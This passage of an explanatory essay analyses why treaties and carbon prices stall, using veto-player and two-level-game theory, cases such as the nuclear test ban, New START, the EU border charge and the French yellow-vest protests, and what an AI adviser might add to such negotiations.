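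Penalties also seem to help in the laboratory. In the experiment in *Learning from regulatory failure*, 96% of groups sharing a pool of tokens agreed on a plan to conserve it, but only about a third set up penalties for breaking the plan. The groups with penalties ended with a median of about 398 tokens, compared with 358 for the rest. The groups chose whether to have penalties, so some of the difference may come from the kind of group that chose them.

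Ostrom's conditions are hard to reproduce among countries. Barrett notes that the local groups Ostrom studied were in states that could intervene. The cooperative that managed the inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey, for example, got its authority from national law. The managers of a fishery can also turn boats away, whereas no country can be shut out of a stable climate. But countries can shut each other out of trade, which is how the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer discouraged free riding.

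The economist William Nordhaus has proposed a *climate club* on the same principle. Members would adopt climate policies and give each other trade benefits that outsiders don't get, according to *Earth stewardship*. In the 100-country example, an outsider saves 2.5 by not joining the four. If it lost more than 2.5 in trade by staying out, it would join, and so would every other outsider.

A small club may not be able to impose a penalty large enough to make other countries join. Suppose each member's tariffs cost an outsider 0.05, and outsiders want to join only if the total penalty exceeds 2.5. Four members can impose only 0.2, so nobody joins. With 51 members the penalty is 2.55, and all the remaining countries want to join. Countries could reach that number with a treaty that takes effect only once 51 of them have ratified it. An AI could help by estimating the tariff and the number of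 members needed, but the members would still have to be willing to impose tariffs that raise prices for their own consumers.

### Europe's border charge in 2026

The European Union's carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM) resembles a climate club in some ways. European manufacturers must hold permits for their emissions, and CBAM applies the same carbon price to imports of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. The Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026) describes the policy's purpose as preventing carbon leakage (the movement of production to countries with weaker rules) and promoting decarbonisation worldwide.

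The charge has applied since 1 January 2026, but importers cannot buy the certificates they need to pay it until 1 February 2027, and must hand in the first ones by 30 September 2027 (Delsuax, *The CBAM Definitive Phase*, 2026). Importers of less than 50 tonnes a year of most of these goods are exempt. Mondaq's *Operationalisation And Simplification Of The EU CBAM* (2026) reports a claim that this exempts 90% of importers, while the threshold is meant to keep at least 99% of the emissions covered.

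The rules also deal with private information, since a foreign steelmaker knows its own emissions and the EU doesn't. Importers can use a default figure based on the average for the exporting country, plus a mark-up of 10% in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 30% in 2028 (Maimele 2026, *EU's CBAM just became much tougher*). If the figure before the mark-up is 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, the charge would cover 2.2 tonnes in 2026 and 2.6 in 2028. A cleaner-than-average producer therefore has a growing reason to prove its real figure.

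On 1 December 2026, EU governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to extend the EU's carbon border charge in January 2028 to 417 products made largely of steel or aluminium. Both still have to adopt the deal formally (Reuters, *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy*, 2026).

CBAM is weaker than the club in the example. Its charge depends on the carbon in a product, not on whether the exporting country has joined a club, and it doesn't cover emissions from power stations and cars that serve people in that country. But it gives other governments a reason to price carbon, because importers can deduct a carbon price already paid in the country of origin, which lets that country's government keep the revenue.

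The EU could adopt the charge without getting every country's consent, and other countries object to this most. India and South Africa have repeatedly criticised the charge as unilateral, and the argument came up again at the COP30 climate summit in November 2025, as Alfonso Medinilla recounts in the Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026). Maimele estimates that the charge, with the extension as first proposed, would cover about 30% of South Africa's exports to the EU. Better analysis of the policy would not make South Africa's government more willing to accept that cost.

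Support inside Europe has limits too. Some policymakers wanted to suspend the charge on fertilisers to help farmers, and the December deal includes a procedure for temporary exemptions in "serious and unforeseen circumstances". By Barrett's reasoning about threats, the charge will influence other governments only if they expect the EU to keep it when it raises prices at home.

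## How can a few actors block a treaty that most support?

Treaties usually give objectors more power than South Africa has over the EU's border charge. Some treaties need the agreement of every negotiating state, others need particular states to ratify, and each government has to satisfy its own legislature. A few states or legislatures can therefore block a treaty that most of the others want, even if nobody is free riding.

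In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000), the political scientist George Tsebelis sets out a general theory of this power, based on whose agreement is needed to replace an existing policy. He calls these actors veto players. A new Greek law needs a majority in one parliament. A new US law needs the House, the Senate and the president, unless two-thirds of both chambers override the president's veto. Tsebelis predicts that the status quo becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows and as their preferences move apart.

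### A treaty on a scale from 0 to 100

Suppose a treaty's strictness is measured from 0 (no limits) to 100 (the strictest limits anyone has proposed). Three actors, whose ideal levels are 30, 60 and 90, must all consent. Each prefers whichever option is closer to its ideal.

| Status quo | Actor at 30 accepts | Actor at 60 accepts | Actor at 90 accepts | All three accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 to 40 | 20 to 100 | 20 to 100 | 20 to 40 |
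| 35 | 25 to 35 | 35 to 85 | 35 to 100 | Nothing new |

With the status quo at 20, the least willing actor is 10 points from its ideal of 30 and accepts any treaty closer than that, so the limit is 40. With the status quo at 35, it is only 5 points from its ideal, and every stricter treaty is further away. The other two actors reject anything looser, so no treaty can pass, although both would like a much stricter one.

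The actor at 60 does not affect either result, because any change that suits the actors at 30 and 90 also suits the one between them. Tsebelis calls the middle actor "absorbed". An AI that persuaded it to want 80 instead of 60 would not change either result, and neither would an AI that made the keenest actor keener. Much public argument about treaties is probably wasted on people whose consent was never in doubt.

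If new evidence instead moved the least willing actor's ideal from 30 to 45, all three would accept anything between 35 and 55. The others could also offer it a concession on another issue. If its ideal stayed at 30, a treaty at 50 would take it 15 points further from its ideal and bring each of the others 15 points closer to theirs. Everyone would gain if the least willing actor valued the concession at more than 15 and the others gave up less than 30 between them.

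When the winset is empty, advice helps only if it changes what the least willing actor wants or adds something to the package. With the status quo at 20, however, the winset extends to 40, so negotiators who insist on 50 will fail, and an adviser who works out the limit could save the treaty. Tsebelis shows that whoever makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer can choose its favorite point in the winset. The actor at 90 would offer 40, and the actor at 30 would offer 30.

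Events can also move the status quo. If it slipped from 20 to 10, the least willing actor would accept anything up to 50.

### Bargaining at two tables

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes a national leader as playing two games at once, one with foreign leaders and one with parties, ministries and interest groups at home. A deal made abroad has to win approval at home, where the choice is yes or no because any amendment reopens the talks with the other countries. A country's winset is all the agreements that would win approval there. Two countries can agree only where their winsets overlap.

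A leader can therefore break a promise unwillingly, because the legislature refuses to approve the deal. Putnam calls this involuntary defection. It happens only because negotiators are unsure what will pass at home. If they knew a deal would fail, they would not sign it. An AI adviser might be able to predict legislators' votes clause by clause, which could keep governments from spending years on a text that has no chance of approval.

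However, governments have a reason to hide what they could get approved, because a negotiator whose legislature will accept very little can demand more from the other side. During the Panama Canal talks, the US Secretary of State warned the Panamanians several times that the treaty had to satisfy at least 67 senators. Each government would use its AI both to help make claims like that and to judge whether the other side's claims were true.

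Putnam's main example is the 1978 economic summit in Bonn. West Germany promised to stimulate its economy, Japan promised to pursue faster growth, and the United States promised to free domestic oil prices. They kept almost all of these promises. In each government, a powerful minority already wanted the policy the foreigners were demanding, and the summit helped it prevail. Helmut Schmidt, the German chancellor, pretended to be reluctant about measures he privately favoured. Putnam concludes that without such allies at home, the deal would have failed "no matter how balanced and intellectually persuasive the overall package." A superhuman adviser might have designed the Bonn package, but the package would still have needed those factions' support.

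### The Senate and the nuclear test ban

The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty. Suppose that 60 senators favor 60 on the scale above, the other 40 favor 30, and the status quo is 35. The first group would vote for anything between 35 and 85, but a treaty needs 67 votes, and the second group would reject anything above 35. Tsebelis shows that a simple majority can almost always find some change it prefers to the status quo, but a larger required majority may not.

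The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans all nuclear explosions, whether military or civilian, failed in this way. President Bill Clinton signed it in September 1996. On 13 October 1999, 48 senators voted in favour, 51 against and one "present", leaving the treaty 19 votes short. In the days before the vote, 62 senators had signed a letter asking for a postponement, but a few determined opponents refused.

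The opponents' two main technical arguments were that other countries could test secretly, especially by setting off a small explosion in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock, and that the United States might be unable to keep its own warheads reliable without testing them. Richard Lugar, a Republican who had supported earlier arms control treaties, voted no partly on these grounds, so they were more than a pretext, at least for him.

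Both objections have become much weaker since then. In 1999 most of the treaty's monitoring network did not exist. More than 90% of its 337 planned facilities are now in place, as Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's organisation, says in Elena Chernenko's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, an interview in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The network detects shock waves in the ground, the sea and the air, and samples the air for radioactive particles. It detected North Korea's first test in 2006, although the explosion was smaller than a kiloton and the network was far from finished.

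Expert panels of the US National Academies reviewed the technical questions in 2002 and 2012. The 2012 panel found that the United States was better able than ever to maintain its weapons without testing and to detect secret tests. A country could still hide a very small explosion, but the panel did not think the United States would need to resume testing in response.

### What answering the objections achieved

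The Senate has not voted on the treaty again. President Barack Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively", but he did not get a vote. The first Trump administration announced that it would not seek ratification.

This suggests that most opponents would have voted no even without technical doubts. It isn't proof, because nobody knows how the Senate would have voted after 2012, and leaders rarely schedule votes they expect to lose. But if the doubts had been decisive for 19 senators, someone would probably have tried again.

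The verification dispute also shifted as the technology improved, and it is now about explosions too small for the network to identify with confidence. President Donald Trump has accused Russia and China of secret tests, which both countries deny. The treaty allows inspectors to visit suspicious sites, and about 250 experts from more than 60 countries have been rehearsing such an inspection in Namibia, but real inspections can't begin until the treaty is in force. Senators who object that small tests are hard to verify are therefore helping to prevent the inspections that would verify them. An AI that found fainter signals in the seismic data could narrow the dispute, but the argument would probably shift to even smaller explosions.

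Even a favourable Senate vote would not bring the treaty into force. The treaty names 44 states that had nuclear weapons or nuclear technology when governments negotiated it, and all 44 must ratify. The Korea Times lists nine whose ratification is missing. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023, saying it wanted parity with the United States, which had not ratified.

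The treaty has accomplished a good deal even though it is not in force. Countries have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945 but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. The treaty doesn't account for all of this decline, since the United States had already stopped testing in 1992. But the monitoring network gives governments some assurance that others are observing their voluntary moratoriums, and Russia still runs its 32 facilities and shares their data. Technical work has therefore helped sustain the moratoriums, but it has not secured the missing ratifications.

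That restraint may not last. The United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume nuclear testing. *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (Comănescu, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a Russian envoy, Mikhail Ulyanov, repeated that Moscow would respond proportionately to any American test.

### When every state has a veto

The test ban nearly failed before it reached the Senate. Governments negotiated it in the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body with 65 members that decides by consensus. India refused to accept the text, partly because it did not commit the existing nuclear powers to a timetable for disarming. Talks ended in August 1996 without agreement, according to *30 years later* (2026) by the campaign group International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which can adopt a treaty by majority vote, and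 it passed by 158 votes to 3. This got around India's veto over the text, but the list of 44 gave India a second veto, over the treaty's entry into force. The Conference on Disarmament has not produced a treaty since.

The need for consensus also ended an attempt to verify the ban on biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits countries from developing or stockpiling such weapons but gives no one the power to check whether they comply. From 1995 its members negotiated a protocol that would have required countries to declare relevant laboratories and accept visits to them. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the talks collapsed.

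The US government argued that the protocol would not catch cheats, because the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon. It also argued that inspections would expose biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. Better analysis might answer the first objection, for instance by finding a pattern of purchases that reveals a weapons programme. But it could strengthen the second, because a more capable inspector could uncover more secrets. Trump told the UN in September 2025 that his administration would pioneer an AI verification system for the convention, but the convention still has no verification system of any kind.

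A majority can adopt a treaty without the objectors, but the treaty may then not include the countries that matter most. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, for example, has no nuclear-armed members.

### New START and the problem of a third party

The Senate approved New START in December 2010 by 71 votes to 26, with 13 Republicans in favour. The treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed them to inspect each other's bases. During the debate, the Obama administration promised about $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain US nuclear weapons, a side payment to senators who worried more about the arsenal than about the treaty. *The Ratification Premium*, a study of arms control politics, finds that dovish presidents can escape domestic constraints by making such deals with other politicians.

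The New START treaty allowed one extension of up to five years. Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin agreed to extend it in 2021, two days before it would have expired. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would respect the treaty's limits. In September 2025, Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year. The two governments reached no formal agreement, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

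Expiry moved the status quo towards 0 on the scale, which should have made a new treaty easier for any government that prefers some limits to none. But Trump wants China to join, which adds a veto player whose ideal is far from the others'. According to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*, China has more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, and insists that they make substantial cuts first. The three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that they promised dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks.

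An AI adviser might recommend a treaty between Washington and Moscow now, with China joining later. American officials have surely considered this. They worry that limits on two countries become less attractive as a third expands its arsenal, and an AI could only forecast what China will do.

### Shipping rules without a formal veto

A few countries can block an agreement even when none of them has a veto. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has 176 member states. Its proposed Net-Zero Framework would tighten emission standards for fuel used by large ocean-going ships and charge ships whose emissions exceed a threshold. The money would reward cleaner ships and help vulnerable countries. Shipping causes 2% to 3% of global greenhouse gas emissions, according to Cyprus Mail's *Shipping climate deal under strain as IMO talks resume in London* (2026).

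In April 2025 governments approved the draft framework by 63 votes to 16. Formal adoption needed two-thirds of the countries voting, a threshold the April vote easily exceeded. Before the adoption vote in October, Trump threatened sanctions against countries that supported the framework, as The Straits Times' *Moment of truth for maritime industry at London meet* reports. Members then voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. The framework had hardly changed since April, but countries now risked sanctions for supporting it. A threat works like a side payment in reverse, by making the status quo more attractive than the treaty.

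The framework survived talks in September 2026 largely intact, according to *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (Schuler, 2026). But at the London meetings that followed, governments were preparing by 3 December to delay adoption again and reopen fuel targets they had already agreed. *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* (Schuler, 2026) reports that this would push the expected start from 2027 to 2029. The committee still had to approve that outcome the next day.

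Most countries still support the framework, according to Dnews' *Greek Shipowners Get Reprieve as Global Shipping Climate Deal Is Delayed Again*. Some of the dispute is technical, such as how to set the thresholds, and an AI could well find a better formula. The United States, however, objects to any global charge on shipping emissions, so no formula for calculating the charge will satisfy it.

Making it more expensive to go without a global deal may do more. Shipping companies want one global rule instead of a patchwork of national and regional ones, and the EU already charges ships for emissions on voyages to its ports. Each new regional charge raises the cost of having no deal for shipowners, including those in countries that oppose the framework. But the lack of a deal will probably never cost the US government enough to change its position.

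### Why keep vetoes at all?

Tsebelis points out that people's opinion of vetoes depends on whether they like the status quo. Requiring consent protects minorities from bearing the burden of what a majority wants. Without that requirement, a majority of the world's governments could vote to put most of the cost of cutting emissions on a few oil exporters, or to forbid India nuclear weapons while its neighbours keep theirs. The test ban cannot take effect until 44 listed countries ratify it, a rule meant to reassure countries that they would not give up testing while a rival stayed free to continue.

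Vetoes can also make promises credible. Suppose the treaty in the example stands at 35, and an election replaces the government at 60 with one at 10. The new government can't loosen the treaty, because the actor at 90 will refuse. The rule that blocks a stricter treaty also blocks a weaker one, so companies deciding whether to build cleaner ships can plan on the treaty staying as it is.

This argument works only if leaving a treaty takes as much agreement as joining it, but most treaties let a member withdraw after giving notice. In the United States, joining a treaty takes the votes of 67 senators, but presidents have withdrawn without asking the Senate, as George W. Bush did in 2002 with the treaty limiting missile defences and Trump did in 2019 with the one banning intermediate-range missiles. The Senate's veto is still somewhat useful as a filter, since a treaty that wins 67 votes usually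 has supporters in both parties, but it is a much weaker guarantee than it appears.

Some groups of countries have agreed to give up vetoes. Until the mid-1980s, European governments made most of their joint decisions unanimously. The Single European Act, which took effect in 1987, let them pass many laws by a qualified majority, and within about five years they had adopted hundreds of measures to complete the single market. Every member had to consent to losing its veto, and each did so because the others would lose theirs too, in a field where all expected to gain from trade. Nuclear-armed rivals have no comparable reason to let others outvote them.

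### Going around the Senate

US presidents can avoid the two-thirds rule by joining an international agreement on their own authority, through an executive agreement. The United States joined the 2015 Paris climate agreement this way because a new climate treaty had little chance of getting 67 votes in the Senate. In 1997 the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that set limits for rich countries but not for developing ones.

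The negotiators designed the Paris climate agreement so that it would not need the US Senate's approval. Each country sets its own emissions target and must report on it, but is not obliged to meet it. In the final hours in Paris, American officials noticed that the text read that developed countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide emission cuts, which could have created a new legal duty and a reason to consult the Senate. The organisers changed the word to "should" and described the original as a drafting mistake.

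A superhuman adviser could give this sort of help. It would have spotted the word sooner, and might find similar openings that people miss in other negotiations. In this case the change weakened the agreement's legal force but kept the United States in.

The United States did not stay in the Paris Agreement for long. It joined under Obama in September 2016, and Trump announced in June 2017 that he would withdraw. The agreement barred members from giving notice in its first three years and then required them to wait another year, so the exit took effect only in November 2020. Biden signed the papers to rejoin on his first day in office, and the country was a member again 30 days later. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

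A Senate vote might not have prevented this. Also in January 2026, Trump ordered the United States out of the parent climate convention, which the Senate had approved in 1992. The reversals followed elections in which climate policy divided the parties, and neither kind of agreement could stop a president who wanted to leave.

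## Why do the losers from carbon pricing defeat the winners?

Both of Trump's exits from the Paris Agreement followed campaigns against the cost of climate policy at home. Opponents in other countries have run similar campaigns, often against a price on carbon dioxide emissions, the measure economists recommend most. In 2019, 3,354 American economists signed a statement in *The Wall Street Journal* calling for a carbon tax whose revenue would return to households in equal payments.

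A company that burns coal pays for the coal but not for the damage its emissions do to other people. A carbon price charges the company for some or all of that damage. Suppose one factory can cut emissions for $20 a tonne, another can do it for $80, and the government wants to cut 200 tonnes. If it orders each factory to cut 100 tonnes, the cuts cost $10,000. If it charges $50 for every tonne emitted, the first factory cuts all 200 tonnes because that costs less than the charge. The second factory pays the charge, and the cuts cost $4,000. The government doesn't need to know which factory can cut emissions more cheaply.

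A carbon tax sets the price directly. In an *emissions trading system*, the government fixes the total number of emission permits, and trading among firms determines their price.

### Who pays and who gains

Suppose a carbon price would cost five fuel companies $30 million each a year and benefit 10 million households by $20 each. The country would gain $50 million overall. But each company could sensibly spend millions to stop the policy, while a household with $20 at stake has little reason to read about it. Olson's theory of groups predicts this imbalance between concentrated losers and diffuse beneficiaries.

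Real carbon prices face worse odds than this, because most of the benefit is a safer climate, shared with billions of people abroad and with future generations, none of whom can vote on the policy. The 2035 Initiative's *Rebate schemes haven't fixed the politics of carbon pricing* points out that the costs appear quickly in energy bills and petrol prices.

Sometimes, however, the losers are many. Millions of drivers each lose a little from a carbon tax, yet they can organise against it, contrary to the same theory. They see the price of fuel every time they fill up, and a petition or an opposition party can easily bring them together. Fuel companies have an interest in helping. The British Academy's *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation* notes that these companies can pass the cost of a carbon price on to consumers or lobby to prevent it. A company that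 passes the cost on gains allies for its lobbying.

### Is free riding the wrong diagnosis?

The theory of free riding treats each country as a single decision-maker. *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (Aklin and Mildenberger 2020) argues that conflict inside countries explains climate policy better. If free riding were the main obstacle, they reason, governments would match each other's efforts and do little without a treaty to restrain free riders. After reviewing data, archives and interviews, they conclude that governments have adopted climate policies regardless of what other countries did, with or without such a treaty.

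Colgan, Green and Hale (2020), in *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change*, describe a conflict between owners of things that cause climate change, such as oil fields, and owners of things that climate change threatens, such as coastal property. Each side tries to protect the value of what it owns. Colgan, Green and Hale call the conflict "existential" when an owner could entirely lose something of central importance, as a coal company could. A policy that makes coal plants less valuable leaves their owners with less money and influence for the next fight, while a successful campaign against the policy leaves them with more.

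Colgan and colleagues' best example is Saudi Arabia, which worked to undermine the UN climate panel's report on limiting warming to 1.5°C because cuts by any country would reduce the value of its oil. A free rider would have welcomed other countries' cuts. Colgan and colleagues also report that the five largest private oil companies spent more than $200 million a year on climate lobbying.

Defenders of the free-riding theory have a good reply. Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, point out that standard models don't predict that countries will match each other's efforts, or that they will do nothing at all. In the example with 100 countries, each country did better by not cutting emissions, whatever the others did, so none had a reason to match another's cuts.

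Free riders may also cut some emissions without a treaty. Suppose each tonne avoided is worth $100 to the world but $10 to the country that avoids it. A self-interested government would make only the cuts that cost less than $10 a tonne, so it would have a climate policy, but a much too weak one. Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) were not persuaded by this argument in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*.

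Newer evidence also casts doubt on a simple version of free riding, assumed in many models, in which countries do less when others do more. *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking* (Melnick 2025), a working paper, compares climate laws in 199 countries and the EU from 1990 to 2024. Countries passed more laws after years in which others had passed more, even after Melnick allowed for each country's own trend. He suggests that governments learn from each other that green policies can pay, but he does not claim to have proved it. Something else, such as falling solar prices, could have pushed many governments in the same direction. He also notes that domestic conflict is compatible with free riding between countries.

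Free riding probably helps explain why most governments set weak climate targets, while domestic conflict better explains why a particular carbon price survives or is repealed. The distinction matters for an AI adviser because a government can redesign its own tax but can't set another country's emissions.

### Prices that fell and prices that survived

Six attempts to make consumers pay a carbon price ran into trouble in different ways:

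| Case | Price per tonne | Main use of the money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 2012–14 | A$23, then A$24.15 | Tax cuts and higher benefits | Parliament repealed it |
| Washington State, 2016 ballot | $15, then $25 and rising | Lower sales tax | 59% voted no |
| Washington State, 2018 ballot | $15 and rising | Clean energy and other environmental projects | 57% voted no |
| France, 2014–18 | €7, rising to €44.60 | Mostly the general budget | Government cancelled further rises |
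| Canada's consumer charge, 2019–25 | C$20, rising to C$80 | Rebates to households | Government set it to zero |
| EU's second emissions market | Not yet trading | Partly a fund for vulnerable households | Start delayed from 2027 to 2028 |

Australia's government compensated households for its carbon price. Its Treasury expected the price to cost the average household A$9.90 a week and the compensation to be worth A$10.10. Tony Abbott, the opposition leader, campaigned to "axe the tax", won the 2013 election and repealed the price in July 2014, but kept the tax cuts that were part of the compensation. The compensation couldn't protect the carbon price because voters could keep the tax cuts after the repeal.

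Washington State voters rejected two carbon-pricing proposals, in 2016 and 2018, that would have used the revenue differently. Opponents of the 2018 proposal raised more than $31 million, mostly from oil companies, which was about twice what its supporters had. But campaign spending can't be the whole explanation, because the 2016 proposal lost by more even though its opponents spent far less.

In 2021 the state's legislature created an emissions trading system, which also raises the price of petrol. It gave free permits to refineries and other industries that compete with producers elsewhere. BP, the largest funder of the 2018 opposition, supported the system. When opponents put repeal on the ballot in November 2024, 62% voted to keep it. By then the revenue was paying for popular programs, including free public transport for people under 18, so repeal would have left some voters worse off.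 One state is weak evidence, but the result suggests that a carbon price is easier to defend once it has visible beneficiaries.

Canada's carbon price also had visible beneficiaries, at least on paper, because the government returned most of the revenue to households. Mark Carney, who became prime minister in March 2025, had long supported carbon pricing. But he called the consumer charge divisive and ended it from 1 April, just before an election, while keeping the price on large industrial emitters. Carbon tax revenue worldwide fell 20% in 2025 to $27 billion, largely because of this decision, according to H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen*.

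The EU's second carbon market would put a carbon price on the fuel people use in cars and homes. Several governments feared a backlash, even though the EU had planned a fund of up to €86.7 billion to soften the cost. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed to delay the market by one year as part of a deal on cutting emissions 90% by 2040. The delay was one of the concessions that helped persuade reluctant governments to accept the target.

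Despite these defeats, carbon pricing is growing. Direct carbon prices now cover just over 29% of global greenhouse gas emissions, according to the World Bank's *Carbon pricing raises over $107 billion in government revenue* (2026). It reports 87 policies, seven more than a year earlier, and an average price of nearly $21 a tonne, double that of a decade ago. Zawya (2026) lists India, Japan, Mauritania, Serbia and Vietnam among the countries with new schemes.

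Emissions trading systems raised more than 70% of carbon pricing revenue in 2025, according to H2 Bulletin. Most of them charge power stations and factories, so consumers pay slightly higher prices for electricity or cement and rarely see a separate tax. A visible tax can also last. Sweden has taxed the carbon in motor fuel since 1991, and the rate is now above €100 a tonne. But it cut other taxes when it introduced this one, and it charged industry much less for decades.

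Many of the surviving prices are also weaker than they look. Carbon prices cover 29% of the roughly 53 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases the world emits each year, or about 15 billion tonnes, and they raise $107 billion, which is about $7 a tonne. Much of the gap between $7 and the average price of $21 probably comes from permits that governments give to firms for free. Firms can sell these permits, so they still gain by cutting emissions, but they avoid most of the bill. Even $21 is far below the US Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 estimate that a tonne of carbon dioxide does about $190 of damage.

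The losers often get a lower carbon price, a later start or an exemption rather than defeating the policy.

### What the French believed about a carbon tax

In November 2018, hundreds of thousands of French people began protesting against rising fuel prices, wearing the yellow vests that drivers keep in their cars. The government had planned to raise its carbon tax to €86.20 a tonne by 2022 but froze it at €44.60.

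A few months later, the economists Douenne and Fabre asked 3,002 people what they thought of a different policy (*Yellow vests, pessimistic beliefs, and carbon tax aversion*, 2022). The carbon tax would rise by €50 a tonne, and the government would return all the new revenue to the public in equal payments. Petrol would cost 11 cents more a litre, and each adult would receive €110 a year.

Douenne and Fabre estimated from household spending data that 70% of households would gain money from a carbon tax paired with equal payments. Rich households spend more on fuel than poor ones, so they would pay more of the tax. Yet only 14% of survey respondents expected their own household to gain, and 10% approved of the policy. Most also doubted it would reduce pollution.

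Douenne and Fabre compared people who were just eligible for a payment with similar people who just missed out, and calculated that being convinced that they would gain made people 50 percentage points more likely to accept the policy. This suggests that correct information could win over many opponents if they believed it.

Douenne and Fabre (2020) used each respondent's answers about heating, cars and travel to predict whether the household would gain or lose from a carbon tax. They told some respondents the result, and that such predictions were right five times out of six. Among those who would gain but had thought they would lose, only 12% then expected a gain, according to *Yellow Vests, Carbon Tax Aversion, and Biased Beliefs*, an earlier version of the study.

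A simple calculation shows how stubborn this is. Suppose someone thinks she has a 30% chance of gaining, and then learns that a method with five-in-six accuracy predicts a gain. If she trusts the method, she should raise her estimate to

(0.3 × 5/6) / (0.3 × 5/6 + 0.7 × 1/6) ≈ 68%

Only people who initially put their chance of gaining below about 17% should still expect not to gain after seeing the prediction. Those who kept their view were therefore either very sure of it or did not trust the prediction. An AI that was right 49 times out of 50 should convince almost anyone who believed it was that accurate, but greater accuracy wouldn't persuade people who doubted it.

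Respondents gave more weight to news that they would lose from the tax than to news that they would gain, especially if they already opposed it. This bias was stronger among highly educated people, so it doesn't seem to come from an inability to follow the argument.

The information had a clearer effect among households close to breaking even. Those told they would gain were 27 percentage points more likely to believe they wouldn't lose than those told they would lose. Rivers, Woerman and Yassin (2023), in *Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion (2022)*, reanalysed the data and confirmed this average effect. They agreed that prior attitudes made some difference, but urged caution about the finding that yellow vest supporters responded much less than people who already accepted the tax.

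### Rebates that people already receive

The French policy was hypothetical, so respondents had no payment to check the claim against. Canada and Switzerland did pay rebates, and Mildenberger, Lachapelle and colleagues (2022) studied both countries in *Limited impacts of carbon tax rebate programmes on public support for carbon pricing*.

Researchers surveyed the same Canadians five times between February 2019 and May 2020, before and after the first carbon tax rebates. About 80% of households received more than they paid in carbon tax. But support for the tax in Ontario ended within two percentage points of where it began, and support in Saskatchewan rose by only five points, to 32%. In July 2019, soon after the rebates went out, 55% of respondents in Ontario and 75% in Saskatchewan knew they had received one. Respondents in Saskatchewan guessed on average that their rebate was C$268, but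 the true average was C$444.

The researchers then showed half of 605 people a copy of their own tax return with the correct rebate marked on it. These people raised their estimates of the rebate but did not become more supportive of the tax. They also became more likely to think that the rebate didn't cover what the tax cost them, especially if they supported the Conservative Party, which opposed the tax. Party loyalty affected support for the tax far more than the rebate did. In Ontario, 75% of Liberal supporters backed carbon pricing in the last survey, compared with 32% of Conservative supporters.

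Information worked a little better in Switzerland, where residents get their rebate as a discount on health insurance. Only 12% of Swiss respondents knew that the government returned carbon tax revenue to the public, although it had done so for more than ten years. When the researchers pointed out the discount, support for the existing tax rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a small effect, and support for a higher tax did not change.

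Canada's government tried to make its rebates more noticeable. The Smart Prosperity Institute (2022) reported that the government planned to replace the tax credit with separate payments, which people received every three months from July 2022. The consumer charge ended less than three years later. High inflation and a determined opposition campaign also hurt the charge, so the payments may have helped somewhat, but not enough to save it.

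### Which opposition is a mistake?

The French figures allow a rough estimate of how much advice could raise acceptance of a carbon tax. If 70% of households would gain and 14% expect to, at least 56% would gain without expecting it. If all of those households were told they would gain and 12% believed it, about 7% of all households would change their minds. Becoming convinced raises acceptance by about 50 percentage points, so overall acceptance would rise by 3 or 4 points. If all of them believed it, acceptance would rise by about 28 points. An AI adviser that people trusted could therefore raise acceptance much more than one that only made better estimates.

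Some of the distrust is reasonable. Before the protests, the French government had used most of its carbon tax revenue for the general budget, so people had reason to doubt that a new tax would come with a lasting payment. Canada's rebates did stop when its carbon charge ended. An adviser can't settle doubts about what a future government will do by showing that people currently receive more than they pay in tax. The protesters also had complaints besides the carbon tax. IDDRI, a French policy institute, mentions the loss of public services, insecure work and a feeling of powerlessness.

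People can also disagree about what counts as a gain. Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer found that most households came out ahead when it counted only the charge and the rebate. When it added the expected effects on wages and investment income, the average household came out behind. Neither calculation included the benefit of less climate damage. A Canadian who thought the policy would make her poorer might have been right about her total income, even if her rebate was larger than what she paid through the charge.

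Other opponents are right that they would not gain financially. In the French proposal, about 30% of households would not have gained. Douenne emphasises that households with similar incomes can fare very differently. Someone who heats with oil and drives a long way to work pays much more than a neighbour who does neither. More precise advice would tell these people how much they would lose. It could also help the government design exemptions or payments for them, although each exemption gives other groups a reason to ask for one.

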